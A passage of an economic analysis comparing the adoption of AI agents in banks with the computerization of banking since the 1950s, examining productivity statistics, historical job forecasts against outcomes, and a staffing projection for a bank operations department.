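For AI agents, old systems are the nearest equivalent to the building in Boston. In KPMG's *Banking industry technology survey results*, banks ranked integration with existing systems as the top barrier to AI, ahead of legal uncertainty and poor data. In the June survey, 63 percent of respondents named access to usable data as one of the biggest challenges in deploying agents, and 41 percent named having the skills to oversee them. The Cambridge report found that firms in emerging economies were further along in deployment than firms in rich countries. Older systems in rich countries could explain this, but so could differences in how firms in each country rate themselves.

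Shared standards have so far mattered less for agents than they did for check images. An agent that corrects an address or writes a reconciliation report works inside one bank and doesn't need other banks' agreement, so computerized posting is a better comparison. But if three banks each use their own agent to trace a missing payment, they will have to agree on what one agent may ask another and whose answer to accept.

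Liability gives banks a reason to be cautious about adopting AI. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of the Cambridge survey, stresses that financial firms remain responsible for systems supplied by vendors. Third-party products made up 53 percent of the AI systems that UK firms rated as highly material, up from 35 percent two years earlier, so banks are increasingly responsible for software they did not write.

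Regulators seem to be affecting what agents may do more than whether banks have them. The FCA set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, about four weeks after the survey in which 80 percent of firms already had agents. A firm that is unsure of the rules can let an agent draft a payment and have a person release it.

Agents that draft, match and summarize will probably spread through large banks faster than computers did. Agents that move money without review seem more likely to spread slowly, as check images did, with the technology ready years before banks change their procedures. In 1964, three-quarters of the banks that used computers did not use them for savings accounts, so a survey of agent adoption could ask about each task separately. For each one, it could ask what share of cases an agent finishes without a person repeating the work.

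## What productivity statistics showed

By 1980, 97 percent of U.S. banks had some computerized operations, up from 21 percent in 1965. Yet output per hour in commercial banking fell by 0.4 percent a year between 1978 and 1983, according to Belitsky and colleagues. Economists called this combination of heavy computer spending and weak measured productivity the "productivity paradox" and found it in much of the economy.

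Individual departments reported very large savings over the same years. One bank received 16 to 19 bags of coins and currency a day from a commercial customer, and three tellers spent five hours each processing it. After the bank bought a small computer and two counting machines, one teller did the job in an hour, with half an hour of help from a second. Labor fell by 90 percent, from 15 hours to 1.5, and the savings paid for the equipment in ten months.

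Part of the paradox arises because a large labor saving in one operation can add very little to the whole industry's productivity. Suppose bookkeeping and proofing take 20 percent of a bank's labor and computers cut that by 45 percent, the middle of the usual range in the 1960s. The bank then needs 9 percent fewer hours, so its output per hour rises by about 10 percent. Spread over 13 years, that is 0.7 percent a year. The BLS measured 0.8 percent a year for 1970 to 1983, but the close match is a coincidence because the 20 percent is hypothetical.

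Brynjolfsson made a similar calculation for the whole economy in a review of the research, *Information Technology and Productivity* (1992). The stock of information technology was then worth about 10 percent of a year's national output. If it earned a return of 20 percent, it had raised output by 2 percent over some 30 years, or less than 0.1 percent a year. That was too small to distinguish from the ordinary ups and downs of the 1970s.

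### How the BLS measured a bank's output

A bank has no obvious unit of output, so the BLS index counted transactions, mainly checks, electronic transfers, savings deposits and withdrawals, and new loans, along with the number of trust accounts. It combined the counts according to the labor that each kind of item took in a base year. Here is how that works for an invented bank where a check takes 0.01 hours and a loan takes 10 hours in the base year:

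| | Base year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Checks | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Loans | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Hours this work takes at base-year rates | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Hours the staff actually worked | 20,000 | 27,000 |

Output rose 50 percent, hours rose 35 percent, and output per hour rose 11 percent. The productivity index reflects any saving in hours per check, but not the benefit of clearing a check a day sooner or letting a customer withdraw cash at midnight.

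The 0.8 percent is also an average of much larger yearly swings. Output per hour fell by more than 6 percent in each of the recession years 1974 and 1980, because demand for banking services weakened while banks kept adding hours. In 1983 it rose by about 10 percent. Starting or ending the series a year or two later would have produced a noticeably different trend.

The national accounts were even less useful for this purpose. Statisticians calculated the growth of bank output from the growth of bank labor, so measured output per hour could not change, whatever banks did with their computers.

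### Humphrey's two methods

Humphrey (1991), in *Productivity in Banking and Effects from Deregulation*, estimated total factor productivity, which compares output with all of a bank's inputs instead of labor alone. He counted five inputs: labor, buildings and equipment, checking deposits, small savings and time deposits, and money that banks borrowed in financial markets. His production method uses the quantities of these inputs:

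productivity growth = output growth − average input growth

His cost method uses their prices:

productivity growth = average growth in input prices − growth in cost per unit of output

Both averages weight each input by its share of total cost. He applied each method to two measures of output, the BLS transactions index and the inflation-adjusted value of deposits and loans:

| Growth a year, 1977–87 | Transactions | Value of deposits and loans |
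|---|---|---|
| Production method | 0.00% | −0.07% |
| Cost method | 0.60% | 0.50% |

The results change little with the output measure, but they differ by about 0.6 percentage points between the two methods. In theory the methods should give the same answer, so the gap comes from imperfect data. The uncertainty is wider than this gap, because the production method gave results as low as −0.64 percent when Humphrey used other price indexes for buildings and equipment.

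Output per worker on the BLS index rose 1.4 percent a year over the same decade. Total factor productivity growth was lower, mainly because banks were losing deposits on which they paid no interest. These checking deposits shrank by 3.5 percent a year after inflation, while savings and time deposits grew by 5.9 percent. Staff and buildings made up less than a third of a bank's total costs, so deposits had the largest effect on total factor productivity. But interest is income to the depositor, not labor or equipment that the bank has used up, so output per worker is more useful for forecasting clerical work.

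### When growth picked up

Bank productivity growth picked up in the early 1980s, more than 20 years after the first ERMA went into regular use. Berger (2003), in *The Economic Effects of Technological Progress*, used a later version of the BLS series and found that output per hour grew 2.26 percent a year in 1967–73, fell 0.15 percent a year in 1973–82 and grew 3.23 percent a year in 1982–2000. Furlong (2001), an economist at the San Francisco Fed, calculated growth of 2.8 percent a year for 1983–99, compared with 0.7 percent in the ten years before. The two estimates for the slow period differ mostly because Furlong's includes 1983.

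Berger gave two reasons to suspect that the BLS overstated the improvement. Banks moved back-office staff into service bureaus, often sister companies, where their hours no longer counted as bank labor. The expense category that includes payments to these bureaus grew from 10 percent of banks' operating expenses in 1979 to 25 percent in 1994. Banks also began paying depositors more interest in place of free services, which saved staff time without improving how the work was done.

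Individual operations still improved faster than the industry as a whole. Between 1990 and 2000, the Federal Reserve's cost of processing an electronic payment of the kind used for direct deposit fell by 83 percent after inflation, and the cost of a large wire transfer fell by 59 percent. Output per hour in banking as a whole grew by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year.

In 2012 the BLS changed its index. Royster (2012), in *Improved measures of commercial banking output and productivity*, explains that the labor weights were out of date because the Federal Reserve had stopped the survey behind them in 1999. The BLS replaced them with revenue-based weights and added services that banks sold for fees, such as investment banking, insurance and securitization (packaging loans for sale to investors). The revision raised measured output growth for 1987–2010 from 2.4 to 3.8 percent a year. The new weights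 account for about 0.5 points of the increase, and the added services and other changes account for the remaining 0.9. Measured growth in output per hour rose from 2.6 to 3.9 percent a year.

The revised series begins in 1987, so it cannot show whether the 0.8 percent figure for 1970–83 was too low. Some of the added growth also looks less impressive in hindsight, because securitization services grew 22.8 percent a year from 1987 to 2000 but shrank 23.1 percent a year from 2007 to 2010, during the mortgage crisis.

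### Testing the explanations

**Branches and new services.** Banks spent part of the savings on staff for new branches. Productivity improved once branches got busier, as we would expect if the new branches had held it down. Humphrey found that inflation-adjusted deposits per branch fell to about $28 million in 1982, then rose to about $36 million by 1988. New services probably mattered less. The BLS estimated that the main activities missing from its index, such as investment advice and safe deposit boxes, accounted for a little over 4 percent of bank employment.

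**Unmeasured convenience and speed.** Customers gained a good deal that the index left out. A customer who took cash from a machine instead of writing a check could even lower measured output. But unmeasured benefits explain a slowdown only if statisticians were missing more of them than before. The economists Martin Baily and Robert Gordon corrected the national figures for finance, insurance and real estate, and their results allow a test:

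| Growth in output per hour, a year | Before 1973 | 1973–87 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official figures | 1.4% | −0.4% | 1.8 points |
| Correction | +1.1 | +2.3 | |
| Corrected figures | 2.5% | 1.9% | 0.6 points |

On these numbers, measurement error accounts for about two-thirds of the slowdown. The table depends on one pair of researchers' corrections, though, and it covers the whole sector. Banking was only a fifth of that sector, excluding owner-occupied housing. Some services also got worse over those years. The economist William Nordhaus, commenting on Baily and Gordon's work, cited the decline of doctors' house calls and of windshield wiping at gas stations.

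Factories offer another check because statisticians measure their output better than that of services. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports clear computer-related gains in manufacturing but not in services, which had bought most of the computers. That suggests service output was poorly measured. But earlier factory studies in Brynjolfsson's review were discouraging too, and one found that a dollar spent on information technology returned only about 80 cents. Stephen Roach, another economist in the review, argued instead that manufacturers used computers better because they faced more competition.

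**Weak competition.** Furlong credited deregulation and the competition that followed for much of the pickup in bank productivity. The timing supports this, since the pickup began just as the caps on deposit interest ended, more than a decade before productivity sped up in the rest of the economy. The share of the value of bank output that went to salaries and benefits was steady through much of the 1960s and 1970s and began to fall in the early 1980s. Canada is a partial counterexample. Its banks had long been free to open branches nationwide, yet a study of two large Canadian banks found that information technology did little for productivity between 1974 and 1987.

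Slow reorganization of work remains as an explanation for the delay in productivity gains, because slow delivery of hardware does not account for it. Greenstein found in *Did Computer Technology Diffuse Quickly?* that the average mainframe in use between 1968 and 1983 was never more than six to seven years behind the best. Berger describes a survey of large banks in 1993 and 1994. Banks that had spent more on computer specialists were significantly more efficient, but those that had spent more on computer equipment were not. The survey captured only one point in time, so banks that were already well run may have hired more specialists, rather than become efficient by hiring them.

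Deregulation and late reorganization would each produce a pickup in productivity in the 1980s, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much each contributed. They probably worked together, since banks that could no longer rely on cheap deposits had a reason to reorganize work they had computerized years earlier. AI agents could follow the same pattern, with savings appearing when a bank comes under pressure to cut costs rather than when it installs the software.

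### What mainframes were worth to customers

Bresnahan (1986), in *Measuring the Spillovers from Technical Advance*, avoided the problem of measuring output. He inferred how much mainframes were worth to banks, insurers and other financial firms from how many they bought as computing got cheaper.

Suppose a firm buys 10 units of computing at $100 each, and 50 units when the price falls to $20. It now spends $1,000. If its purchases rose in a straight line as the price fell, it bought an average of 30 units over the $80 drop. The drop was therefore worth $2,400 to the firm, or 2.4 times its spending. Bresnahan estimated that the actual gain, for the years through 1973, was five times what firms had spent.

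To count this as a gain to customers, Bresnahan had to assume that the unregulated parts of financial services were competitive. Competing firms have to pass their savings on, so they in effect buy computers on their customers' behalf. The assumption is weakest for deposits because the interest banks could pay on them was capped. If regulation weakened competition enough to delay productivity growth, it also makes his estimate less reliable for banks. Banks might also have bought computers to win customers from rivals, which adds nothing to the total gain. His result is good evidence that the official figures missed large benefits, but it can't show how much came from check processing.

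### The task-based formula for AI

Economists estimating AI's effect on the whole economy mostly use an extended version of the bookkeeping arithmetic:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × share profitable to automate × cost saving × labor's share of cost

A bank with costs of $100 million might spend half of that on labor. Suppose agents could do tasks that account for 40 percent of the labor cost, or $20 million, and automation is worthwhile for half of those tasks, or $10 million. If automation cuts the cost of those tasks by 30 percent, the bank saves $3 million, a productivity gain of 3 percent. This calculation uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small saving in one activity raises total productivity in proportion to that activity's share of total cost.

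The usual starting point is the economist Daron Acemoglu's low 2024 estimate. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) lists three of his inputs: AI affects 19.9 percent of tasks, it saves 27 percent of the labor cost, and labor makes up 57 percent of the cost. The 27 percent is the average from two experiments, one with call-center staff and one with people doing office writing tasks. Acemoglu also assumed that only about 23 percent of the affected tasks would be profitable to automate. Multiplying the four figures gives a productivity gain of 0.7 percent over ten years.

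A later paper with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), reports experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, and its estimate is about 20 percent over ten years. It keeps two of Acemoglu's inputs, leaves out the discount for profitability and projects that better models will raise productivity on the affected tasks by 175 percent. The last two rows of this table are recalculations:

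| | Tasks affected | Profitable | Saving | Labor share | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 57% | 0.7% |
| 2025 paper | 19.9% | 100% | 175% | 57% | 20% |
| 2025 paper, with the gain as a cost saving | 19.9% | 100% | 64% | 57% | 7% |
| The same, with Acemoglu's profitability discount | 19.9% | 23% | 64% | 57% | 1.7% |

The third row is included because a cost cannot fall by 175 percent. Someone who becomes 175 percent more productive does a task in 36 percent of the old time, saving 64 percent. Even if AI did every affected task for free, the saving would be 19.9 percent of 57 percent, or about 11 percent of total cost. The 20 percent estimate is therefore too high given its inputs, unless people shift their spending heavily toward whatever AI makes cheap.

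The shift may well go the other way. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) models an economy in which one task cannot easily substitute for another, so the work that people still do limits total output. If an agent prepares a thousand payments a minute but an employee must approve each one, the bank can send payments only as fast as the employee approves them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a similar limit in recent work by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti.

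Acemoglu's figure, by contrast, may be too low. His share of affected tasks dates from 2023, before agents could carry out long pieces of work, and his estimate of savings comes from early chatbots and assistants. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling the first three raises the result eightfold, from 0.7 to 5.6 percent. However, *Bridging Distant Ideas* explains that he thought the experiments covered fairly easy tasks and that savings on harder ones would be smaller. A gain of a few percent over ten years seems more likely than either published number, but this is a judgment about the inputs and could easily be wrong.

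These percentages are not directly comparable with the BLS's 0.8 percent for banks, because the formula estimates total factor productivity gains over a decade and the BLS figure was a yearly rate for labor productivity. Having more AI equipment and software also raises output per hour, an effect that *AI and the Economy* (2026) distinguishes from total factor productivity gains.

### What current data can reveal

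Most executives in the 2026 survey had seen no effect of AI on productivity over three years. This is almost no evidence against Acemoglu's estimate, because the gain at his pace would be about 0.2 percent in three years, which no executive would notice. A 20 percent gain spread evenly over ten years would have produced more than 5 percent in the first three, and some executives surely would have noticed that. But the largest gains could come late in the decade.

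National statistics have the same limitation. The high estimate, a gain of 20 percent in ten years, is about 1.8 percent a year. Berger's figures show that annual growth in output per hour in U.S. nonfarm business rose by about 1.2 points after 1995, a change that economists could see within a few years. Economists would never detect the low estimate of 0.07 points a year. So national data could rule out the high estimate fairly soon, but they can't confirm the low one.

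Several of the old measurement problems also recur:

- **Unmeasured quality.** If BNY corrects a payment in minutes instead of hours, the bank has still made one payment. A transactions index would register the improvement only if staff hours fell.
- **Free services.** The revised BLS index measures fee services by their inflation-adjusted revenue. If a bank used agents to produce reconciliation reports and stopped charging for them, measured output could fall while clients received more.
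- **Investment counted as expense.** Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt estimated in *Beyond computation* that official figures might understate the capital connected with computers, including intangible assets such as new ways of working, by a factor of five or more. The time bank staff now spend testing agents and rewriting procedures creates the same kind of asset, with the J-curve as the result.
- **Labor outside the bank.** Banks can move work to a supplier or contractor that uses agents, as they once moved it to service bureaus.

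Outsourcing could produce the largest error in bank figures. Suppose a bank with 1,000 employees gives the work of 100 of them to a contractor, which uses agents and needs 80 people to do it. The bank's output per hour rises by 11 percent, but the gain is 2 percent when the contractor's staff are included.

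## Forecasts of bank jobs, then and now

When offices began buying computers in the mid-1950s, some experts predicted that the machines would displace large numbers of clerical workers. Mark, then head of productivity research at the BLS, reviewed those predictions in 1987 in *Technological change and employment*. Clerical employment had kept rising for three decades, and it grew by 40 percent between 1972 and 1986, to 20.1 million. Mark attributed this mainly to growth in the volume of clerical work, which offset the jobs computers eliminated. Computers also let managers order reports that had been too expensive to prepare by hand, and they created occupations such as programmer and keypunch operator.

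The government's forecasters had been calmer. The BLS published career guides for young people in 1953 (Eber, *Employment Outlook in Banking Occupations*) and 1958 (Paschell and Willis, *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Office Workers*). Its industry studies in 1966 and 1986 included figures for banks. David Roessner, a researcher at Georgia Tech, and his colleagues made the boldest forecast in 1984, predicting that banks would have fewer clerks in 2000 than in 1980.

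| Forecast | Method | Horizon | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eber, 1953: bank jobs keep growing despite machines | Past trends | "Long run," no date | 435,000 in 1952, 949,000 in 1970 | Right direction, no number to score |
| Paschell and Willis, 1958: office jobs grow, but more slowly | Information from computer users | Several years, then the long run | Over 9 million in 1958, 14.3 million in 1972, 20.1 million in 1986 | Right direction, no number to score |
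| BLS, 1966: over 900,000 bank workers | Recent growth, slowed slightly | 1964 to 1970 | At least 949,000 | At least 4% too low |
| Roessner, 1984: 824,000 bank clerks | Expert estimates of time saved per task | 1980 to 2000 | About 1 million | About 18% too low |
| BLS, 1986: 1.7 million in commercial banks | Industry projection assuming moderate economic growth | 1984 to 1995 | About 1.44 million | About 18% too high |

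### The government's forecasts

Eber knew that a few banks were experimenting with tabulating machines for clearing checks, and he thought machines might one day take over check handling completely. He still expected growth in banking to "more than offset" any jobs they removed. Banks had already replaced most hand bookkeepers with machine operators, yet bank employment rose 87 percent between 1936 and 1952. Over roughly the same years, the number of bank accounts per 100 Americans rose from 45 to 71. Eber was right, but his forecast gave no figure and applied only if business stayed strong, so only a fall in bank jobs during strong business could have proved him wrong.

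Paschell and Willis gave several reasons why computers would have little effect for several years. A company might study a computer for months before ordering one, and then it had to train people. Most companies also ran the old process alongside the new one for several months, sometimes for a year or more. After those first years, Paschell and Willis expected clerical jobs to grow more slowly. Clerical employment grew by about 3.3 percent a year from 1958 to 1972 and 2.4 percent from 1972 to 1986. This slowdown fits their forecast, though computers need not be the cause.

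The forecasters were less accurate about who would hold the jobs. They expected offices to hire more men, and thought women's share of clerical work might fall, because computers often ran in shifts around the clock. In commercial banks, women's share of all jobs rose from about 64 percent in 1972 to 72 percent in 1984.

In 1966 the BLS expected growth in bank employment to slow from 3.4 percent a year to 3 percent, partly because of computers. At that rate, banks would have employed about 913,000 people in 1970. Commercial banks alone employed 949,000, and the forecast also covered savings banks, so it was too low by more than 4 percent.

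Twenty years later the Bureau of Labor Statistics made the opposite mistake. In the 1986 study by Belitsky and colleagues, it projected that commercial banks would add jobs at 0.9 percent a year, but employment peaked in 1989. The agency's index of commercial bank jobs, *Employment for Finance and Insurance*, fell from 105.6 that year to 98.2 in 1995 and 96.4 in 2000. Applying the index to the 2000 count of 1.42 million jobs gives about 1.44 million for 1995. The two series define banks slightly differently, so this estimate could be off by a few percent.

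An error of only 1.4 percentage points a year in the growth of either output or output per hour would have been enough to cause the whole miss in the jobs forecast over 11 years. Productivity growth in banking rose by more than 1.4 points in the 1980s.

Bankers did no better, predicting branch closures and teller cuts about 25 years too early. In a 1983 survey of 200 bank executives, respondents expected 19 percent of fully staffed branches to close within five years and customer-operated machines to cut the number of tellers by 17 percent. But commercial banks employed slightly more people in 1988 than in 1984, and there were more tellers in 2002 than in 1985.

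Two simple rules provide a check on the BLS forecasts. One assumes that employment doesn't change, and the other assumes that it keeps growing at its recent rate.

| Year forecast | BLS forecast | No change | Recent growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | At least 4% too low | 19% too low | 2% too low |
| 1995 | 18% too high | 5% too high | 57% too high |

Extending the trend worked very well in the 1960s but would have failed badly in the 1980s. In its 1986 projection, the BLS sensibly cut the growth rate of 3.7 percent a year by three-quarters, but that was not enough. There had been a warning in 1981, when the number of nonsupervisory workers in commercial banks stopped growing. In *Occupational employment projections*, Silvestri and Lukasiewicz (1985) also expected growth in clerical jobs to slow considerably by 1995, but they too did not project a fall.

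### How Roessner predicted a fall

Roessner thought the usual ten-year forecasts were too short to give governments time to react, so he looked ahead to 2000. His team of ten worked in six steps:

1. They forecast which office technologies would arrive and when. They expected optical scanners and voice recognition to be in widespread use by 1992, and artificial intelligence to be writing its own software by 1998.
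2. They described each clerical job by how much time it spent on six functions: input, processing, output, keeping a database, communications and monitoring. This was meant to separate the work from the machines then used for it.
3. They asked eight banking experts and eight insurance experts, in two rounds, how automation would change the structure of office work. This technique, called a Delphi survey, lets experts revise their answers after learning what the others think.
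4. The team itself estimated how much time the new technology would save in each group of jobs. Members made estimates, discussed them and estimated again.
5. They projected the workload by extending past growth in a straight line, and reduced it by the time saved to get the number of clerks.
6. They varied the assumptions and compared the results with the answers from the survey.

The most likely case for banking came out like this:

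| Year | Clerks needed with 1980 methods | Time saved | Clerks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1,100,000 | 0% | 1,100,000 |
| 1985 | 1,326,000 | 7% | 1,228,000 |
| 1990 | 1,551,000 | 19% | 1,261,000 |
| 1995 | 1,781,000 | 37% | 1,121,000 |
| 2000 | 2,001,000 | 59% | 824,000 |

In Roessner's calculation, the workload grows by about the same amount each year while the time saved grows by more each year, so the number of clerks must eventually fall. The calculation has the same form as the staffing identity, with workload in place of volume and time saved in place of lower unit labor time. All of the forecast decline comes after 1990, when he expected scanners and artificial intelligence to take effect.

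In 1986 two economists reviewed this forecast along with others and rejected it. They had three main objections:

- **Demand.** Roessner extended the workload in a straight line whatever happened to costs. The economists thought that savings this large would lower prices, and that customers would then buy more banking services. Computers might also lead to new services.
- **Slippage.** He seemed to make no allowance for bottlenecks, downtime and the other reasons why offices rarely achieve the savings that engineers calculate.
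- **Equal savings.** By 2000, every group of bank jobs was supposed to need between 39 and 47 percent of its 1980 time. But between 1970 and 1978, computer operators' share of bank employment had risen 116 percent and telephone operators' share had fallen 60 percent.

They also argued that nobody could forecast technology more than ten years ahead. They thought an absolute fall in clerical employment across the economy was extremely unlikely for the foreseeable future, and that shaping policy around the possibility would be "sheer folly."

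### Bank clerks in 2000

Checking the forecast requires a count for the same kinds of institutions, but the government's classification changed between 1980 and 2000. In 1980 it counted savings banks as part of banking but put savings and loan associations and credit unions elsewhere. By 2000 it grouped them all together. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Industry-Specific Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*, the closest category to clerical work is "office and administrative support," which includes tellers.

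| Institutions counted | Clerical staff in 2000 | Roessner's error |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial banks only | 897,000 | 8% too low |
| All depository institutions except savings institutions and credit unions | About 986,000 | 16% too low |
| All depository institutions except credit unions | 1,145,000 | 28% too low |
| All depository institutions | 1,279,000 | 36% too low |

The second row is an estimate that excludes credit unions and savings institutions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 1,279,430 clerical workers in all depository institutions, including 134,430 in credit unions. Savings institutions had about 251,000 employees. If 63 percent of them were clerical, the same share as in all depository institutions, excluding them removes another 159,000 clerical workers.

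Commercial banks alone are too narrow to match Roessner's figure of 1.1 million clerks. They had roughly 1.37 million employees in 1980, and a little under two-thirds of bank staff were clerical, which gives about 880,000 clerks. The best match is probably the second row plus some savings banks, or about 1 million. By that measure, bank clerical jobs fell by perhaps a tenth in 20 years, while Roessner predicted a fall of a quarter. On a slightly wider definition, they didn't fall at all.

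The outcome supports the objection about slippage more than the one about demand. Roessner's projected workload grew by an average of 3 percent a year. That looks reasonable, since the BLS measured bank output growth of 2.4 percent a year for 1987 to 2010 on its old index and 3.8 percent on the revised one. His time savings look too large. By Berger's figures, output per hour in banks rose by 3.2 percent a year from 1982 to 2000, so a given amount of work took about 44 percent less time by the end. Applying that reduction to Roessner's workload gives 1.13 million clerks, much closer to the count than 824,000. This test is rough because Berger's figures cover all bank employees, not just clerks.

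When computers save a large share of clerks' time, a modest error in forecasting the savings becomes a larger error in forecasting jobs. If banks save 59 percent of that time, they need 41 clerks for every 100 they would otherwise have had. If they save 50 percent, they need 50 clerks, which is 22 percent more.

The objection about equal savings was right for only some jobs. The next table matches Roessner's groups to occupations in commercial banks in 2000, though the match is rough because the job titles changed.

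| Share of bank clerical jobs | 1980 | Roessner's forecast for 2000 | Actual, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tellers | 37.4% | 35.2% | 36.4% |
| Secretaries | 7.7% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 5.8% | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| Clerical supervisors | 5.3% | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Typists and word processors | 2.7% | 3.0% | 0.1% |
| Mail handlers | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Computer and office machine operators | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% |

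Roessner was very close on tellers and bookkeeping clerks, who made up more than two-fifths of the total. His forecast for typists was far too high. It implies about 25,000 in banking in 2000, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics found 640 in commercial banks. Most of the typists' work disappeared once managers typed their own letters. He also did not forecast customer service representatives separately, and they held 95,000 jobs in commercial banks by 2000.

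Roessner was right, however, about when employment would peak. He gave figures only for every fifth year, and they peak in 1990. Commercial bank employment peaked in 1989. The economists who dismissed his forecast would have given policymakers no warning of the decline. But Roessner may have been right partly by luck. Optical scanning came later and was less complete than he expected, and Cabot Bank's software could read only 57 percent of check amounts in 1999. Software that could write useful amounts of code arrived more than 20 years later than he expected. Bank mergers, which his method left out, also contributed to the decline.

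Wassily Leontief and Faye Duchin made another well-known forecast in the 1980s with an input-output model, which records what each industry buys from the others. In such a model, a change in one industry's methods affects employment in the rest. They compared an economy that adopted computers with one in which nothing but computers could raise productivity. The economists who reviewed Roessner objected that this comparison economy could never exist. They also noted that Leontief and Duchin had word processors spreading at the same rate in every industry, although banks already had many of them and could not save the same labor twice. Such a forecast estimates how many jobs computers make unnecessary, which a count of actual workers can't confirm or refute.

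### Current forecasts

Published forecasts for bank jobs in 2025 and 2026 are mostly less explicit than Roessner's. American Banker's *'A Pac-Man': AI is on the cusp of eating up bank jobs* collected several in spring 2025. The largest figure came from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service for investors, whose survey of 93 global banks found that they planned to eliminate 200,000 jobs. The table compares it with the JPMorgan and Barclays forecasts described earlier.

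| | 93 global banks, January 2025 | JPMorgan, May 2025 | Barclays, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast or plan | 200,000 fewer jobs | 10% fewer operations staff | 5,000 job cuts |
| Forecaster's interest | Banks want to show investors that AI will pay off | Same | Same, and AI may make ordinary cost cutting look better |
| Base | All staff, total not reported | Operations staff | All staff, about 5% |
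| Horizon | Not reported | Five years | Not reported |
| Gross or net | Unclear | Net, since it is a headcount | Gross |
| Since then | No matching count | Whole bank had 2,000 more people in late 2025 than a year earlier | 1,000 cuts already made when announced |

Only JPMorgan's forecast has a base, a horizon and a net figure, so only it could be scored like the old ones in the table above. Scoring it will still be hard unless the bank keeps reporting operations staff separately and does not move the work to a contractor.

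People who sell AI or advice made vaguer predictions. Steve Mordue, who runs Digital Labor Factory, told American Banker that AI was very close to answering 99 percent of customers' questions. He also expected it to affect loan officers' jobs within six to twelve months. That period ended in spring 2026, but "affect" is too vague for the prediction to be checked. Chris McGee of the consulting firm AArete said that AI would certainly replace jobs. He suggested that agents could handle margin calls (demands for more collateral when a client's investments fall in value) and that banks could move the staff to business improvement projects, for which his firm might well be hired.

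Chris Nichols, an executive at SouthState Bank, took the opposite view and said that no technology had ever taken jobs in the long run. This is false for particular jobs, such as bank typist. It may be true for the total number of jobs in the economy, but a bank can learn very little from that about its own operations department. As an executive who wants employees to use AI, Nichols also has good reason to reassure them.

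The same article reports that the number of people in AI-related roles at 50 large banks rose 12.6 percent in the six months to March 2025. These workers are the equivalent of the programmers and operators that banks hired in the 1960s, and a gross forecast leaves them out.

U.S. bank employment began falling before banks had useful AI agents. KBRA Financial Intelligence, which analyzes bank data, put the loss from early 2023 to the end of 2025 at about 81,000 jobs. Against a total of around 1.45 million, that is about 2 percent a year. JPMorgan's forecast for operations staff implies the same rate, so meeting it would only continue the industry's existing trend and would not show that agents had had an unusual effect.

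The decline also slowed as agents arrived. Regulatory filings from more than 4,400 banks show that full-time staff fell by a net 4,076 in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, much less than in the two years before. Agents may still have had an effect, because the earlier cuts may have ended for unrelated reasons.

Early 2026 looks somewhat different. Employment in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series *All Employees, Commercial Banking* fell from 1,373,500 in December 2025 to 1,356,600 in March 2026, or 1.2 percent in three months. The figures aren't seasonally adjusted, and December was about 6,000 higher than November, so part of the fall may be temporary staff leaving after the holidays. Measured from November, the fall is 0.8 percent. Comparing March 2026 with March 2025 would be much more informative.

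### A projection for 1,000 operations staff

Suppose a bank has 1,000 people in operations and begins giving work to agents this year. Its staff in five years depends on five inputs:

staff = 1,000 × (1 + G)^5 × [1 − A × S × (1 − E) × (1 − C)]

G is the yearly growth in volume. A, the automated share, is the share of the department's labor spent on tasks agents can take on. S is the share of those tasks that the bank has converted after five years. E is the share of labor on converted tasks that people still do because of exceptions. C is the new control and support work as a share of the labor removed.

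| Input | Central | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| G: volume growth a year | 3% | 0% to 5.5% | Central from bank output since 1987, high from checks in 1957–64, low assumed |
| A: automated share | 40% | 20% to 60% | Assumed |
| S: converted in five years | 71% | 33% to 100% | Evidence from earlier technology: conversion takes 7 years, as with ERMA at Bank of America (central), 15 years, as with check images (low), or 5 years or less, as at many large banks in the 1960s (high) |
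| E: exceptions | 40% | 20% to 76% | High from Cabot Bank, central and low assumed |
| C: control and support | 27% | 10% to 51% | Central from the bank with 600 bookkeepers, high from Cleveland Trust in about 1970, low assumed |

None of the evidence comes from AI agents. The 76 percent for exceptions may be too high for agents, since they can do some of the work that earlier machines left to people.

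With the central values, agents can take on the work of 400 people, and the bank converts 71 percent of it, the work of 286. People still handle 40 percent of that as exceptions, so the gross saving is 171 jobs. Control and support work adds back 46, leaving a net saving of 125. The remaining 875 people would be enough if volume stayed the same, but it rises 16 percent in five years, so the department needs 1,014.

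The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Input changed | Fewest staff | Most staff | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume growth | 875 (0% a year) | 1,143 (5.5%) | 268 |
| Automated share | 942 (60%) | 1,087 (20%) | 145 |
| Adoption speed | 956 (100% converted) | 1,092 (33%) | 136 |
| Exceptions | 966 (20%) | 1,101 (76%) | 135 |
| Control and support | 980 (10%) | 1,062 (51%) | 82 |

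Volume growth affects the result most, nearly twice as much as the automated share does. It applies to the whole department and compounds every year, whereas each of the other inputs affects only the work that agents touch. This ranking depends on the ranges assumed for the inputs. If the bank were confident that volume would grow by 1 to 4 percent a year, the difference would shrink to 145, the same as for the automated share. A bank can probably forecast its payment volume better than it can guess what agents will be able to do, so the automated share may be the greater source of uncertainty.

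Control and support (C) affects the result least here, partly because C covers only planned work. If staff must later correct agents' mistakes, the extra labor could cancel the entire saving, as in the payment repair example.

The department shrinks to 568 people if all five inputs take the values that reduce staff most, and grows to 1,297 if they all take the opposite values. Neither extreme is likely, but if a forecaster gives a single number without the inputs behind it, that number could fall anywhere between them.

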